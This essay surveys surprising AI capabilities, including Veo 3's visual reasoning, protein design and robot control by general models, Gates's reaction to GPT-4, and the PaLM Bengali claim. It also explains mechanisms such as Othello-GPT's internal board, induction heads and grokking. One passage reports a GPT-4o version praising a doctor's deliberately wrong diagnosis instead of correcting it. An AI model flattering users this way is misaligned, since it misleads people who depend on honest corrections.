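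The researchers turned every problem into a video. They gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame, along with a written instruction, and treated the eight-second video it generated as the answer. To have it trace the edges in a photograph, they asked for an animation in which the edges turned into black outlines and the objects then faded away. For a maze, they asked for a red circle that slides along the white path and stops on a green circle.

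The researchers first tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the videos themselves. Some tasks tested vision, such as sharpening a blurred picture or picking out an object in a crowded one. Others tested whether the model could show how things burn, float or fall, or whether it could change a scene, for example by removing a background or rolling a burrito. The last group required several steps in the right order, such as sorting numbers or fitting shapes into holes. The researchers took any success in twelve attempts as a sign the model had the ability, and a success rate close to 100% as a sign it was reliable. Of the standard vision tasks, only removing visual noise resembles anything developers explicitly train such models to do.

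Seven more tasks got a proper measurement, which brought the total to 18,384 videos. In one of them Veo 3 had to mark out each object in a picture with a flat colour. The usual score for this compares the area the model marked, A, with the area a person marked, B:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

A perfect match scores 1 and two areas that do not overlap score 0. Veo 3 averaged 0.74 on simple pictures with one to three large objects, about the same as Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, and below specialised programs. On edge detection it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised program. This comparison is a little unfair to Veo 3, because it often outlined leaves and tyre treads that the people who prepared the test had not traced.

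Veo 3 found a legal route through 78% of the 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced only about half a year earlier. As with Codex, repeated attempts raise the score considerably. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on average once in seven attempts would score about 78%. For the edges and the coloured objects, the researchers also picked the best of the ten videos, and for the coloured objects the best frame within it, which requires knowing the right answer.

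Veo 3 could complete visual analogies ("this is to that as this is to what?") that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on those that involved reflection or rotation, which means its errors were systematic. It also could not show how to fold laundry or plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

The wording of requests to Veo 3 mattered as much as it had for early language models. When the model had to complete a random pattern to make it symmetrical, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst. Veo 3 also marked out objects better on a green background than on a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because so much film footage uses green screens. If so, the training data shaped this skill much as recorded games had shaped the chess model's play.

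A language model may have solved some of the puzzles, because Google's service uses one to rewrite each instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues accept that this probably happened with sudoku. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google language model, the starting pictures for the mazes, the symmetry task and a robot-navigation problem. It could not reliably solve these by itself, so the video model was evidently contributing something in those cases.

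The paper calls these abilities "emergent", meaning that nobody trained for them. It does not compare larger and smaller versions of one model, so the narrower 2022 definition does not apply. The researchers looked for general abilities because language models had acquired theirs from the same kind of training, and they were not surprised to find them. The paper records no earlier prediction that a video model would fail at such tasks. Veo 3 had been on sale for about two months before the study appeared, so this is a fairly clear example of a capability that was present at release but documented later.

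### Designing proteins

In November 2026, two groups reported that general-purpose models could do work previously done by specialised AI systems. The first result concerns proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most tasks in living cells. Many medicines are proteins that attach to a particular target in the body, and researchers design new ones with models trained on protein data.

In 2025 OpenAI trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*). A year later, the company announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Users can describe the shape they want in ordinary language. For one target protein, the model proposed ways the designed protein might interact with it, then wrote and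 ran programs to look for shapes and amino acids that would support those interactions.

The protein company Onava made and tested the designed proteins. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, and 35 of the 322 tested (10.9%) did. The numbers of successes for the five targets were 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. The second experiment involved rewriting parts of antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 128 (70%) still bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of five antibody medicines (66%). These rates are not directly comparable with the 10.9% in the first experiment, because the models had a working protein to start from.

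In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the success rate was lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because success depends heavily on the choice of targets.

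Results looked better in computer tests. In one, a model has to build a new protein around a fixed fragment. An unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements in 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks and that they are weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be stable, safe and effective.

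OpenAI built a specialised model in 2025, which suggests that it did not then expect a general one to be good enough. This inference is weaker evidence than a written forecast. A few months before the November result, SecureBio, an outside team that tested OpenAI's June 2026 model for dangerous biological skills, noted in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows. Running such a workflow is easier than inventing the shapes, but anyone who had read the report would have found the November result less startling.

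### Driving a robot

The second result came one day later, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put several of them in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from the home and light industry. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

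GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes when playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

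Specialised systems kept an advantage in this sort of handling. In October 2026, a simulated contest called RoboColiseum compared four leading general models with programs built to control robots. According to the Chinese report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 华尔街见闻, the general models were well ahead at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot easily. The model therefore already had some of the skill it had seemed to lack and needed only the right prompt to use it, as GPT-3 had needed "Let's think step by step" to reason.

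Anthropic had published something close to a contrary expectation for robots. In July 2026 it reported from its own experiments that frontier models "cannot control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy", meaning a separate program that has already learned to turn instructions into movements. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed. Four months later Artificial Analysis published its 61 successes. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing the models of the day and added that newer ones had made real gains. It also found that results depend heavily on how a model connects to the robot, and the two tests used different set-ups.

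Earlier in the year, researchers from Nvidia and three American universities asked twelve leading models to write robot-control programs. None could match the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. But the gap closed when the models could make several attempts and correct their work, which suggested that reliable robot control by AI models was coming.

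Few people could have predicted from earlier results how fast robot control would improve. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control systems on an index based on the odds of beating a reference system. The leader's score rose 2.4-fold from August 2025 to August 2026. At that pace, it would have grown by about a quarter over the next three months, but it grew more than ninefold, and general language models took the first two places from systems designed for robots. On tasks that demand precision, the index had shown no measurable progress for a year before the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold between August and November.

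## What surprised Bill Gates and other technology leaders?

In 2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates chose a test for OpenAI's language models and had a rough idea of how long they would need to pass it. That is closer than most people come to recording what they expect of AI before it surprises them.

### The biology exam

Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. On his early visits he saw GPT-2, a robot arm meant to handle objects as well as a person can, and programs that played the video game Dota. In a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled that the language models had not convinced him, even after OpenAI built GPT-3. He did not think a language model would learn the way a person does when they read a biology book and can then use that knowledge both to pass a test and to create new medicines.

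In mid-2022, Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school students. The model had to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he picked biology because the exam calls for critical thinking as well as facts. He expected the challenge to take two or three years.

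OpenAI's leaders brought an early version of GPT-4 to a dinner at Bill Gates's house in September 2022. On an exam, it got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the exam a 5, the highest grade. Someone then asked it what to say to the father of a sick child, and Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have managed. He made the story public in an essay the following March, which Prakash (2023) reported in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*.

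In the 2025 retelling, Gates added that the model got one question completely wrong. Its other answers had been so good that the people at the dinner kept assuming the mistake was theirs. The model had made a mathematical error, and Gates says they only later understood that early models were weak at mathematics. OpenAI had published evidence of this weakness in 2020, when it reported GPT-3's poor results at multiplication, so a reader of that paper would have had more reason to expect the error than the 59 correct answers.

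Gates's two accounts differ a little. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI had needed "just a few months", and in 2025 he remembered about six. In the essay he presented the challenge as the product of his excitement about OpenAI's progress, while on the podcast he stressed his doubts. He may have felt both. He published his estimate of two or three years only after he knew the result, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand.

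OpenAI was probably much less surprised than Gates. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months, so the model he saw in September may well have been in training already when he set the challenge. The company's leaders very likely tried it on similar questions before bringing it to his house. Gates made his estimate without knowing how far they had got, so he was astonished partly because OpenAI had kept its progress secret.

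The model may also have seen some of the 60 questions, or similar ones, during training, since the web contains a great deal of biology, including practice questions for this exam. Gates had ruled out training the model specifically for the exam, but neither of his accounts mentions a search for the questions in the training data, like the one GPT-3's researchers made for their arithmetic problems. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the six good open-ended answers, although the expert's grade does not rule it out.

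In 2025 Gates still found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI did not understand how its own system stored the knowledge it used. "Where is the president's birthday stored in there?" he asked. A programmer could point to the entry in an ordinary database, but in a language model the fact is somehow in the weights, and Gates said that researchers had only begun to get a sense of how. The exam result had surprised him only by coming sooner than he expected, but he had also expected people to store knowledge in machines by some explicit method, not through "implicit statistical training".

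### A year spent on the opposite view

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft at the time, also had doubts. He told the same podcast that GPT-3 had seemed to him to parrot the web in a nice way, without real intelligence. DALL-E, OpenAI's first image generator, partly changed his mind. In 2021 it drew a chair shaped like an avocado, which Bubeck took as a sign that the model had some understanding of both things and could merge them. He still thought that such systems could not reason.

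He set out to prove it mathematically for the autoregressive transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. After a year he had something he thought reasonable to show, and he took it to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research. He also brought an example of a task that he believed no large language model would ever be able to do. Gates mentioned that OpenAI's team had recently shown him a new model, GPT-4, and suggested trying the example on it. The model solved it immediately.

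A single success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Bubeck's surprise is also more convincing than most, because he had spent a year working on the opposite view and the story does not flatter him. But one solved problem does not show that GPT-4 could reason in general. Bubeck did not say what the problem was, so listeners cannot check whether a solution was already on the web. By the time he told the story, he had moved to OpenAI, which benefits from it.

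Although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, Bubeck and Lee, like Gates, were outsiders to GPT-4's development. Lee says the project was very secret and he could discuss it with few people. He tested the model on parts of the US medical licensing exam and much else, and hardly slept for about a week while he wrote up the results in a report of roughly 200 pages. Then, before doctors could use GPT-4, he and two co-authors wrote a book about what it might do for medicine. "We just made a bunch of guesses," he said of the book in 2025. These accounts are evidence that GPT-4 was far better than informed observers expected, but not that it surprised the staff who had watched its training.

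### Stunned three times

In August 2026 Gates returned to the subject in a much darker mood. His essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) called for a plan to ensure that the good AI does outweighs the bad. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) carries an interview he gave to The New York Times about the essay. He named three technologies that had stunned him: the graphical user interface, which he saw in 1980; the model that OpenAI's leaders brought to his house in 2022; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he examined closely in 2026. He found AI to be "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming, the subject he knows best.

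Judging by the list, Gates can be stunned by technology that does what its developers intended. Engineers had designed the graphical interface he saw in 1980 to do just what it did, and it astonished him because he realised how much it would matter. Similarly, Anthropic makes and sells Claude Code to write software, so the company did not discover that ability by accident. Gates had not expected the tool to be so good so soon, but his surprise is little evidence of what Anthropic expected.

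A year earlier, Gates had told CNN that AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me", as Coacci (2025) reported in *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’ even*. He gave the example of research tools that gathered material on a complex question and summarised it for him. He said AI could not yet do the most complex programming, and that people in the field disagreed about whether this would take a year or two or closer to ten. If outperforming Gates counts as doing the most complex programming, AI reached that point at the early end of the range. However, he may be a lenient judge of the tool's ability because he has long worked full-time in philanthropy.

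The 2023 essay makes firmer predictions, and some have held up better than others. Gates expected developers to largely fix problems such as wrong answers in mathematics in less than two years. He was roughly right, since AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, a much higher standard than the one he set, 28 months after the essay. He also wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was no more urgent than before the recent advances, and that human-level general AI could be a decade or a century away.

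By 2026 Gates had abandoned both of those judgements. He told GeekWire that he had expected any loss of control to be many years away but was already seeing it, and that experts on the technology were unsure whether they could control it. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks. Control depends partly on how AI tends to behave, not only on what it can do. Still, Gates had unusual access to AI companies, and in less than four years he came to think his published expectations were badly wrong.

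Gates also says that people in the industry are more worried than they admit. He told The New York Times that when they speak openly, colleagues warn them that it could hurt the next round of fundraising. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reports that he named many heads of large technology companies and AI labs and added, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." In his conversation with GeekWire, he made one exception, Elon Musk.

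This testimony is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check what these people say in private. Some of them, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have also voiced their worries publicly. More importantly, worry is not evidence of surprise, since a researcher who had long expected rapid progress could be worried for that reason.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closer to admitting surprise. He disputes some of Gates's proposed solutions but agrees with much of his account of the problems. *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Etzioni told ABC News that even three years ago, he and others didn't know what was happening and how fast. The public may be further behind. In CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal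 blind spot* (2026), Gates argues that most of society still does not know how quickly AI is moving. Even steady progress will seem sudden to people who have not been following it.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist admits

A developer's own surprise is stronger evidence. On September 6, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI puts a lot of effort into making testable predictions, but that its large training runs are fundamentally experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says the resulting system is too complex for anyone to describe fully, which is much the same point Gates had made about the president's birthday.

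Pachocki did foresee the general direction. He writes that around 2017, OpenAI saw that more computing power consistently improved several of its projects, and it sought far more than it had planned. In mid-2023, early results from a project called RLSlow convinced him that the company could scale up the training of models that reason in writing before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves.

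Even OpenAI did not know in 2017 which of its projects would matter most. Pachocki lists work on programs that learn by playing against themselves, on robotics and on language, and calls the language work the most notable only "in retrospect". Gates saw similar projects on his early visits: the game-playing programs, the robot arm and GPT-2. Pachocki's remark makes Gates's failure to recognize the importance of the language models look more forgivable.

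Pachocki also explains why surprises may become harder to detect. Current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. As AI overtakes people in more areas, its exact capabilities also become harder to judge. But he does not name a training run that surprised OpenAI or compare a result with the company's prediction. His essay is good evidence that developers are sometimes surprised, but it does not show how often or by how much.

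Lee described an unwelcome behaviour, rather than a skill, on the 2025 podcast. He tests each new model by giving it an invented patient and a proposed diagnosis with two deliberate mistakes, to see whether it will tell him he is wrong. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o praised his creativity instead, and OpenAI later withdrew that version. Bubeck said that training these models was "still more of an art than a science" and traced such problems to post-training, in which a second model scores the first one's answers and so pushes it towards certain behaviour.

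### The model that "learned" Bengali

In an April 2023 report on AI at Google, Scott Pelley of the CBS programme "60 Minutes" said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. His example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know" (Virtualization Review, 2023). James Manyika, a senior Google executive, then said that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali".

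The program was PaLM, the large language model behind Google's new chatbot, Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, found in Google's paper on PaLM that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. She explained that a model trained on Bengali text will readily produce Bengali when prompted in Bengali, and that no AI can speak well-formed languages "that you've never had access to".

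French made up almost the same small share of GPT-2's training data as Bengali did of Google's, and GPT-2 had translated French four years before the broadcast. The two cases differ mainly in how the companies presented their results. Radford and colleagues measured the amount of French and published the figure right where they said the result surprised them. Google had also published its figure, but viewers of "60 Minutes" heard that its model had no training in Bengali.

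Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman, Jason Post, said the company had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English, but not to translate between them or answer questions. This narrower claim is plausible and means only that nobody designed those skills, which is true of nearly everything a pre-trained model can do.

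Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger version of the claim in 2022, when he told a developers' conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". That would make its translations more impressive, but it is hard to be sure that text from the web contains no such sentences, as the French in GPT-2's data had shown.

Google already knew about this skill in 2023, since Pichai had shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali on stage about a year earlier. By then GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to translate without special training, so a specialist would have expected a larger model to manage some Bengali.

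The linguist Emily Bender asked what Manyika meant by "all of Bengali" and how anyone had tested it, and AIwire (2023) reports that she called the idea disingenuous. The broadcast gave no translation score that could have answered her. Pelley said that PaLM had no training in Bengali, which is plainly false. Manyika did not go that far, but his talk of a discovery fitted Pelley's version well, and few viewers could have known that a model can learn a language from its training data without being specifically taught to translate it.

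### Does surprise sell?

Mitchell wrote that belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". Google had a reason to impress people that spring. Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot in February, and Google had just released Bard in response to the new competition, which the broadcast described as a race for dominance, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. Bender argued that companies also benefit because people who believe that AI systems develop mysterious powers by themselves find it harder to regulate the technology and easier to blame the system instead of the company that built it.

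Critics have made a related charge against Gates. He acknowledges deep financial ties to the technology industry and says the profits from his investments will go to his foundation, CTV News reports. Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance, responded to his August essay within a day. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI*, Bryson (2026) writes that his assurance that developers will fix AI's errors "plays well with trying to prop up genAI valuations". She also rejects his claim that this technological revolution differs from earlier ones, citing European Central Bank work that has so far found no evidence of a break between generative AI and the internet.

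Bryson was criticising the whole essay, not Gates's account of his own surprise, and she agrees with him about crime, cybersecurity and the risks to children. Her charge also fits some of his statements better than others, since a promise that errors will disappear may well reassure investors, while a call to tax AI use, reserve some jobs for people and make safety reviews mandatory is much less likely to. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* judged that the essay did not read like a sales pitch, unlike the manifestos in which the heads of AI companies tend to present their own firms as the ones that can make the future safe.

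If Gates is right that warnings make fundraising harder, then companies have reason to express amazement and hide alarm. The Bengali story expressed only amazement, and it did Google no harm until somebody looked up the training data. Pachocki's essay is more mixed. He praises GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than an earlier model, meaning better at trying to do the right thing by human standards, and argues that the world needs powerful AI for defence, which suits a company that sells it. But he also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants outside bodies to enforce limits on development.

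A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't prove them false. PaLM did answer questions in Bengali, although Google's publicity was misleading about how it gained that ability. OpenAI also benefited from the biology exam, because Gates went on to call its model the most important advance in technology since the graphical interface. But an outside expert had graded the answers. Pachocki's admission is harder to dismiss as advertising, because a company that cannot fully predict its own models gives regulators a good reason to inspect them.

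## How does training for one task produce ability at others?

Pachocki's description of AI as "grown more than designed" doesn't explain how an ability grows. Researchers can partly explain this, but mostly from experiments on models far smaller than the ones people use.

### What it takes to predict the next word

Suppose a training text contains "48 + 76 = 124", with 124 as a single token. The model's loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to 124. A model that can only narrow the answer to between 100 and 199 spreads its probability evenly over 100 numbers, so its loss is ln 100, about 4.6. If it has also learned that 8 + 6 ends in 4, ten candidates remain and the loss falls to about 2.3. A model that can add has a loss near zero. Training to predict the next token therefore favours every partial step towards addition, even though addition is not a stated objective.

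Languages work the same way, as the French remark with its English meaning in GPT-2's training data showed.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised a harder example, a detective story whose last line names the murderer. If there are six suspects, a model that ignores the story can give the right name only about a one-in-six chance. A model can do better by following the clues, or by learning that authors seldom choose the obvious suspect. Real ability would therefore lower the loss, but a simpler trick may lower it nearly as much, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out which it has learned.

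### A board the model never saw

The best-studied case is a model trained on one board game, Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The model had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and was given no information about the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. Its top predicted move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. The researchers also trained a copy on data that left out every game opening on C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate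 was still 0.02%, so memorising games could not explain its performance.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model, using a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. This probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

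A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then let the model finish its calculation. In 1,000 such cases, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that cannot occur in a legal game, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

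Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records whether each disc on the board belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense for a program that must predict both players' moves, since it can use the same calculations for both. A probe that only takes weighted sums was right up to 99.6% of the time when discs were labeled by owner, compared with about 75% when they were labeled by color. To change a disc's owner, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, after which the average error was 0.10 moves.

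The finding holds across more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, and all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full 20 million games. The error rate depended heavily on the amount of data. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch made illegal moves 49.2% of the time after 2,000 games and 10.4% after two million. Prior training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even the best-trained ones erred about 3% to 6% of the time.

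Later work has shown that the internal board is patchier than the first results suggested. Part of it is easy to infer without following the game, because a square that nobody has played on must be empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the board such simple facts reveal, using summaries of the moves that don't track which discs change colour. It concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest in the mine-or-yours coding. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves.

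Researchers who traced individual units in Othello-GPT found many local rules. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. It also does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to have learned a large collection of such rules instead of the single rule for trapping discs that a person would write and use everywhere.

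A model trained on about 140,000 games, most of them from championships, did much worse. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that it may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Most of its games were also invalid when researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games is more robust, but Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% near the end.

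*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks that choose sequences of moves to make board-game models err. The board that a probe read from a model was often more accurate than the model's own prediction, and training a model to represent the board better hardly reduced its illegal moves. The earlier edits show that the internal board can change a model's moves, but these results suggest that it does not always control them.

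### Why learn more than the next move requires?

At any given moment in Othello, many squares have no effect on which moves are legal. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it keeps track of these squares too, though less accurately.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by distinguishing three ways in which training can shape what a model computes at a given token. First, the calculation can directly help predict the next token. Second, the model can use the result when it processes later tokens, which the paper calls pre-caching. Third, a network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at move 40 of a game also happens at move 10.

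They retrained an Othello model and measured how much each of these contributed. For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. This explains why the model represents the whole board, and why it represents some parts less accurately.

The same researchers trained tiny language models on children's stories and blocked the second route in some of them, so that the computation at one token could not prepare anything for later tokens. The blocked models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the others, but they learned simple grammar about as well. This suggests that preparing for later tokens matters mainly for more complex properties of a text.

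### Learning from the prompt

Few-shot prompting needs a separate explanation because the model picks up a task from its input while its weights stay fixed. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information forward from earlier tokens. An induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer.

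Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", treating each word as a token:

1. The earlier head attaches to each word a note of the word before it. The word "sat" now carries the note "comes after *cat*".
2. The model reaches the second "cat" and has to predict what follows.
3. The induction head searches the text for a word with the note "comes after *cat*" and finds "sat".
4. It raises the probability of "sat".

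The procedure works equally well for invented words. After "blick dax wug blick", the model favours "dax", even if neither word appeared in its training text. Ordinary documents often repeat names, phrases and lists, so this copying lowers the loss. Olsson and colleagues propose that a looser version matches words that are similar but not identical. If so, a model prompted with several English sentences and their French translations could continue the pattern by translating a new sentence. GPT-2's developers relied on this behaviour.

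Induction heads form early in training, at about the same time as models get sharply better at using context. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, puts this at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The usual measure is the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. This difference grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the extra context now makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable. Models with only one layer cannot form induction heads and do not show the jump. When researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later.

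Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer model. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

In small models, removing induction heads greatly weakens learning from the prompt, but the 2022 evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later studies removed heads from bigger models, with mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

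That task consists of patterns in invented sequences, which suits a copying mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that a different kind of attention head, called a function vector head, drives learning from the prompt. These heads carry a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". They lie slightly deeper in the network and overlap little with induction heads. Induction heads therefore better explain how a model continues a pattern than how it identifies what a set of examples has in common.

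### From a memorised table to a method

A model can also replace stored answers with a general method. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on half of all possible problems in a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. One network got nearly every training problem right within 1,000 steps, but its answers to the other half stayed close to guesswork for about 100,000 steps. By nearly a million steps, it was answering those correctly too. The researchers named this delayed success grokking.

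Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer model to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the data. Its answers to unseen sums stayed poor until about pass 9,400 and became almost perfect by about pass 14,000.

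The method it had found looks nothing like school arithmetic. The model turns each number into angles on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes a rotation. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which is true only of the right answer. For wrong answers, the five waves partly cancel out. The researchers checked this by removing those waves from the model's calculation, which ruined its accuracy, whereas removing other waves did not.

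The new method had been developing since about pass 1,400, long before it showed in the test results. Training penalized large weights, and a general method needs less weight than a table of thousands of answers. Once the method worked, the penalty gradually removed the table.

Researchers have demonstrated this complete sequence only in small networks on narrow tasks. Large language models are trained on much of their data only once or a few times, rather than thousands of times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it all first. Training also doesn't always produce a general method. Gemma-2-2b, which is far larger than these networks, could add without having learned general rules for addition.

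### More combinations than examples

Some abilities may be new only in the sense that they combine skills the model had already learned. Suppose a model has learned 100 basic skills, such as using a metaphor, explaining a cause or writing about a court case. There are 4,950 ways to choose two of them and 75,287,520 ways to choose five. Even if each of GPT-2's eight million or so training documents had shown a different set of five skills, they would have covered only about a tenth of the possible sets.

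Arora and Goyal argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that ordinary improvement at prediction should also make a model better at combining skills, including in combinations it was never taught. For example, consider a model that succeeds at each skill 80% of the time. If further training halves its failure rate from 20% to 10%, and failures are independent, it will succeed at two skills together 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. It then handles pairs about as well as it used to handle single skills, and no text needs to have taught it any particular pair. The theory assumes that texts mix skills more or less at random, which is only partly true of real writing.

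Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested the idea in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They asked models to write a few sentences on a chosen topic, using every skill in a set drawn at random from a list of about a hundred. Most models had trouble with more than two or three skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and the researchers calculated that it was unlikely to have seen many of those combinations in training. Other language models graded the texts and could have made errors, such as accepting a text that merely named a skill.

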